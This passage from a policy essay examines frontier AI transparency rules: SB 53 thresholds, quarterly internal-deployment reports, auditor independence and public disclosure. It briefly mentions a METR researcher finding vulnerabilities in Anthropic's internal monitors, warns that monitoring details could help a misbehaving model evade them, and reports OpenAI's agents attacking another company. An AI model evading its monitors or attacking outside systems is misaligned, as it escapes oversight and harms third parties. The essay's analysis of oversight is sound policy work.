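| Protection for employees who report violations | Yes, if the violation concerns the company's duties under the law |

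Under the statute's text on CounselStack, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the threshold. A company that promises in its framework to cover all its models might be bound by that promise, but it could argue that the framework is legally enforceable only for frontier models. A company that has never started training a model above the threshold has none of these duties.

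Anthropic routinely publishes system cards anyway, so the public may not have lost much so far. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish how much computing power it used. If a company released a model without a transparency report, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken the law or the model was exempt, just as job applicants in New York City can't tell why an employer has posted no audit. Legislators could fix this with little added burden by requiring each developer to list its models and state which ones exceed the threshold.

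A model can also cross the threshold after its release. Because later training counts towards the total, a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train becomes a frontier model if the developer adds another 2 × 10^25. A modest update could trigger duties that the original release did not. But the definition doesn't mention the computing power used to generate training data. If a developer uses a very large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether any of the large model's computing power would count towards the smaller one's total.

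This problem will grow if training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year as the year before to reach the same ability. A model that took 2.7 × 10^26 operations one year would take 9 × 10^25 the next, and would fall outside the law. To keep covering models of that ability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. The European threshold is 10^25, so it would cover such models for longer, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computing power if it is just as capable.

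In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed choosing which companies to regulate by company-wide traits, such as total spending on AI research and development, rather than by the size of a single model. The rules could then cover the company's activities as a whole, including its internal use of AI. This suits a report on internal risks, since a small model with access to the company's training code may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers customers' questions.

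Company-based coverage has drawbacks as well. A small company with an efficient and dangerous model would not be covered, and a large one might have to write reports about harmless products. Companies could also argue about which spending counts as AI research.

Legislators could combine the two approaches by using size to decide which companies must report, then requiring those companies to report on their most capable models and any model with access to sensitive internal systems. Spending is probably a better measure of size than revenue, because a laboratory that sells nothing falls below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold even if it spends billions on training.

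### What should a report ask?

SB 53 doesn't specify what a quarterly summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that companies and regulators could use, covering what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and who controls their use. The paper includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use it too.

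Several of the questions call for answers that a regulator could track from one quarter to the next:

- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review?
- Do the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the computing power for running models internally goes to those doing sensitive work, averaged over the previous month?

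Other questions, such as what policies govern employees' use of the models, could easily produce the same paragraph every quarter.

One of the most useful questions to ask a company is whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors, and it is even more useful to ask who tried. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Before that, Anthropic could have filed an honest report without mentioning those vulnerabilities, because it didn't know about them.

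Detailed reports could reveal a company's research strategy to rivals, and news that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research might push them to do the same. A description of its monitoring could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get around it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders and publish summaries. They also suggest that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, though running difficult tests regularly takes staff and computing power.

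*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a narrower report that covers only how far developers have automated their own research. Developers would file it confidentially each quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it, much as public companies file 10-Qs and 8-Ks. The report would rely mainly on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time AI had saved, would only supplement those figures.

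The case for singling out automated research is that it could speed up every other danger and outpace the government's rules. Humans may also see less of the work as AI does more of it, so companies would find it easier to start keeping records now than later. These figures would help settle whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly, so even people who doubt that it will should want them.

The figures still need careful definitions. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes to its code each day, and 20 reviewers check a tenth of them. Each reviewer checks 50 changes in an eight-hour day, with 9.6 minutes for each. If the agents start making 50,000 changes a day and the same reviewers still check a tenth, they have less than two minutes for each. The company would report a review rate of 10 percent both times, although the reviews had probably become much worse. To address this, ARI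 also asks whether reviewers have enough time, information and authority to assess the work and stop it.

A company could also make its research look less autonomous by having an employee click "approve" at every step. An auditor could spot this from the timestamps, but a regulator who saw only the quarterly percentages could not.

Companies can evidently produce at least some of these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. This weakens the objection that such reports would be impossibly burdensome. But a legal schedule would prevent a company from stopping when the figures become embarrassing, as it can when it publishes voluntarily.

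### Who checks the report?

Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. California has started by regulating auditors and does not yet require frontier developers to hire them.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 53 still requires no audit. The registry will matter more if the state adopts its November recommendation of independent testing.

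OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international auditing standards were still developing and California might add a conflicting set. The first Illinois audits could come a year before California's registry must open, so the two states could easily end up with different expectations.

Audits also fail when auditors want to please the companies that pay them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from other services. Even under Illinois's independence rules, an auditor could go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again next year.

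*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

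This is better evidence than most studies of disclosure offer, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. The new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developer. But the main lesson still applies to AI. An audit can be nearly worthless if the company picks the auditor and nobody checks the result.

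ARI proposes similar protections. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would have to rotate. ARI doesn't think there are enough good private auditors yet, so government examiners would do all the checking at first. Accredited firms could later take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge whether a framework was adequate. Hiring those examiners would be difficult, given that the governor's budget proposed only two positions for OES's work on SB 53.

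Some evaluators are already working inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

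OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

An evaluator inside a company can ask to see a test that the report left out, or talk to the engineer who ran it. That could do more to expose a misleading report than any template. Anthropic's comparison with banks overstates an evaluator's power, though, because bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't dismiss them. An AI evaluator depends on the company for access and may hesitate to publish findings that could end it. The agreed scope can also exclude the most important question. For example, OpenAI barred investigators of the Hugging Face attack from judging how well the company had responded.

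The companies have good reason to redact some details, since a report describing an unfixed security hole would help thieves. But a two-month delay could make a warning useless if the company releases the model in the meantime. A better rule would let the company remove dangerous details from the public version but give the regulator the full report immediately, along with a list of every redaction and delay. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in their published documents, so extending this requirement to outside evaluators' reports would be a small step.

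### Who should read it?

The greenhouse-gas studies support making reports public. So does the first year of SB 53, because the Midas Project relied on public documents to accuse OpenAI of omitting risk tiers.

The case for confidentiality is stronger in AI than in pollution, because a developer might help criminals by explaining which attacks its monitors miss, while a factory's published benzene releases are of little use to them. A company may also run fewer difficult tests if it has to publish every bad result. ARI's proposal would keep most of the quarterly filings confidential and require public summaries only of information on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less valuable to competitors.

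Delayed publication is another compromise. A company could file a figure confidentially and publish it six months later, once it had fixed any weakness and the commercial secret was worth less. Its managers would know from the start that the public would see the figure, but the facilities Tomar studied also knew that publication was coming and made no significant early cuts. Any improvement might therefore come only after publication, when companies could see one another's figures.

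A third possibility is to put AI safety information in corporate filings. Executives would have to certify it, analysts would read it, and shareholders could sue over false statements. This could repeat the success of the mine-safety rule, but existing filings give little reason for confidence. Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). The share that mentioned AI risks rose from about 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024, but many descriptions were generic.

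In *Crouching tiger, hidden dragons* (2021), Ilan Strauss and co-authors argued that the 10-K's rules let large technology companies reveal little about their free products, because the rules focus on where a company earns its revenue. They wanted companies to disclose operating figures as well as financial ones. The same approach could work for AI if the SEC asked for specific numbers, such as how many safety incidents a company had recorded, rather than another list of risks.

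Even so, securities law is designed to protect investors. SB 53 treats $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as a catastrophe, but that is only 0.25 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $400 billion a year. The company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that investors don't need to know about a small chance of such a loss. The rules also wouldn't cover developers that don't have to file with the SEC. Corporate filings could therefore supplement safety reports but not replace them.

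### Is disclosure enough?

ARI thinks transparency alone is not enough. In a November 2025 paper on why SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, it pointed out that a developer could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under the law to reduce it. A company could also publish a framework saying it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, or drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI wants the government to set minimum standards, check that companies meet them, and step in during emergencies.

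John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, argued in October 2026 that transparency is the right starting point. There is a good case for this view. Nobody knows which safety practices will work best on models that don't exist yet, and a bad standard could make companies spend money on the wrong tests. Reports would let a government compare practices before making one compulsory. They also cost less than a licensing system, and a legislature can add to them later.

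ARI's plan partly addresses the worry about bad standards. The regulator would revise the standards regularly, using companies' practices and independent research, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But ARI says safety margins should never fall below those of the previous cycle. If the regulator set an unnecessarily strict margin early, it could have trouble correcting the mistake.

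The two positions are closer than they sound, because ARI also wants reports, and treating reports as a starting point leaves room for further requirements. They differ mainly over how long to wait before adding them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company before OpenAI's reports had visibly changed anything, which favours ARI's view. But a government that had set detailed standards in January might have missed the same weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment that OpenAI missed.

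A waiting period could give reports more influence without requiring the government to approve every model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research, according to Faisal. If a safety report were due at the start of that period, regulators could read it before the model was used for research, and the developer would want to finish it on time. If regulators could extend the wait only when a report was incomplete, developers would have a reason not to leave things out. They might still rush the report, so someone independent would have to check it, and the wait would have to be long enough for that check.
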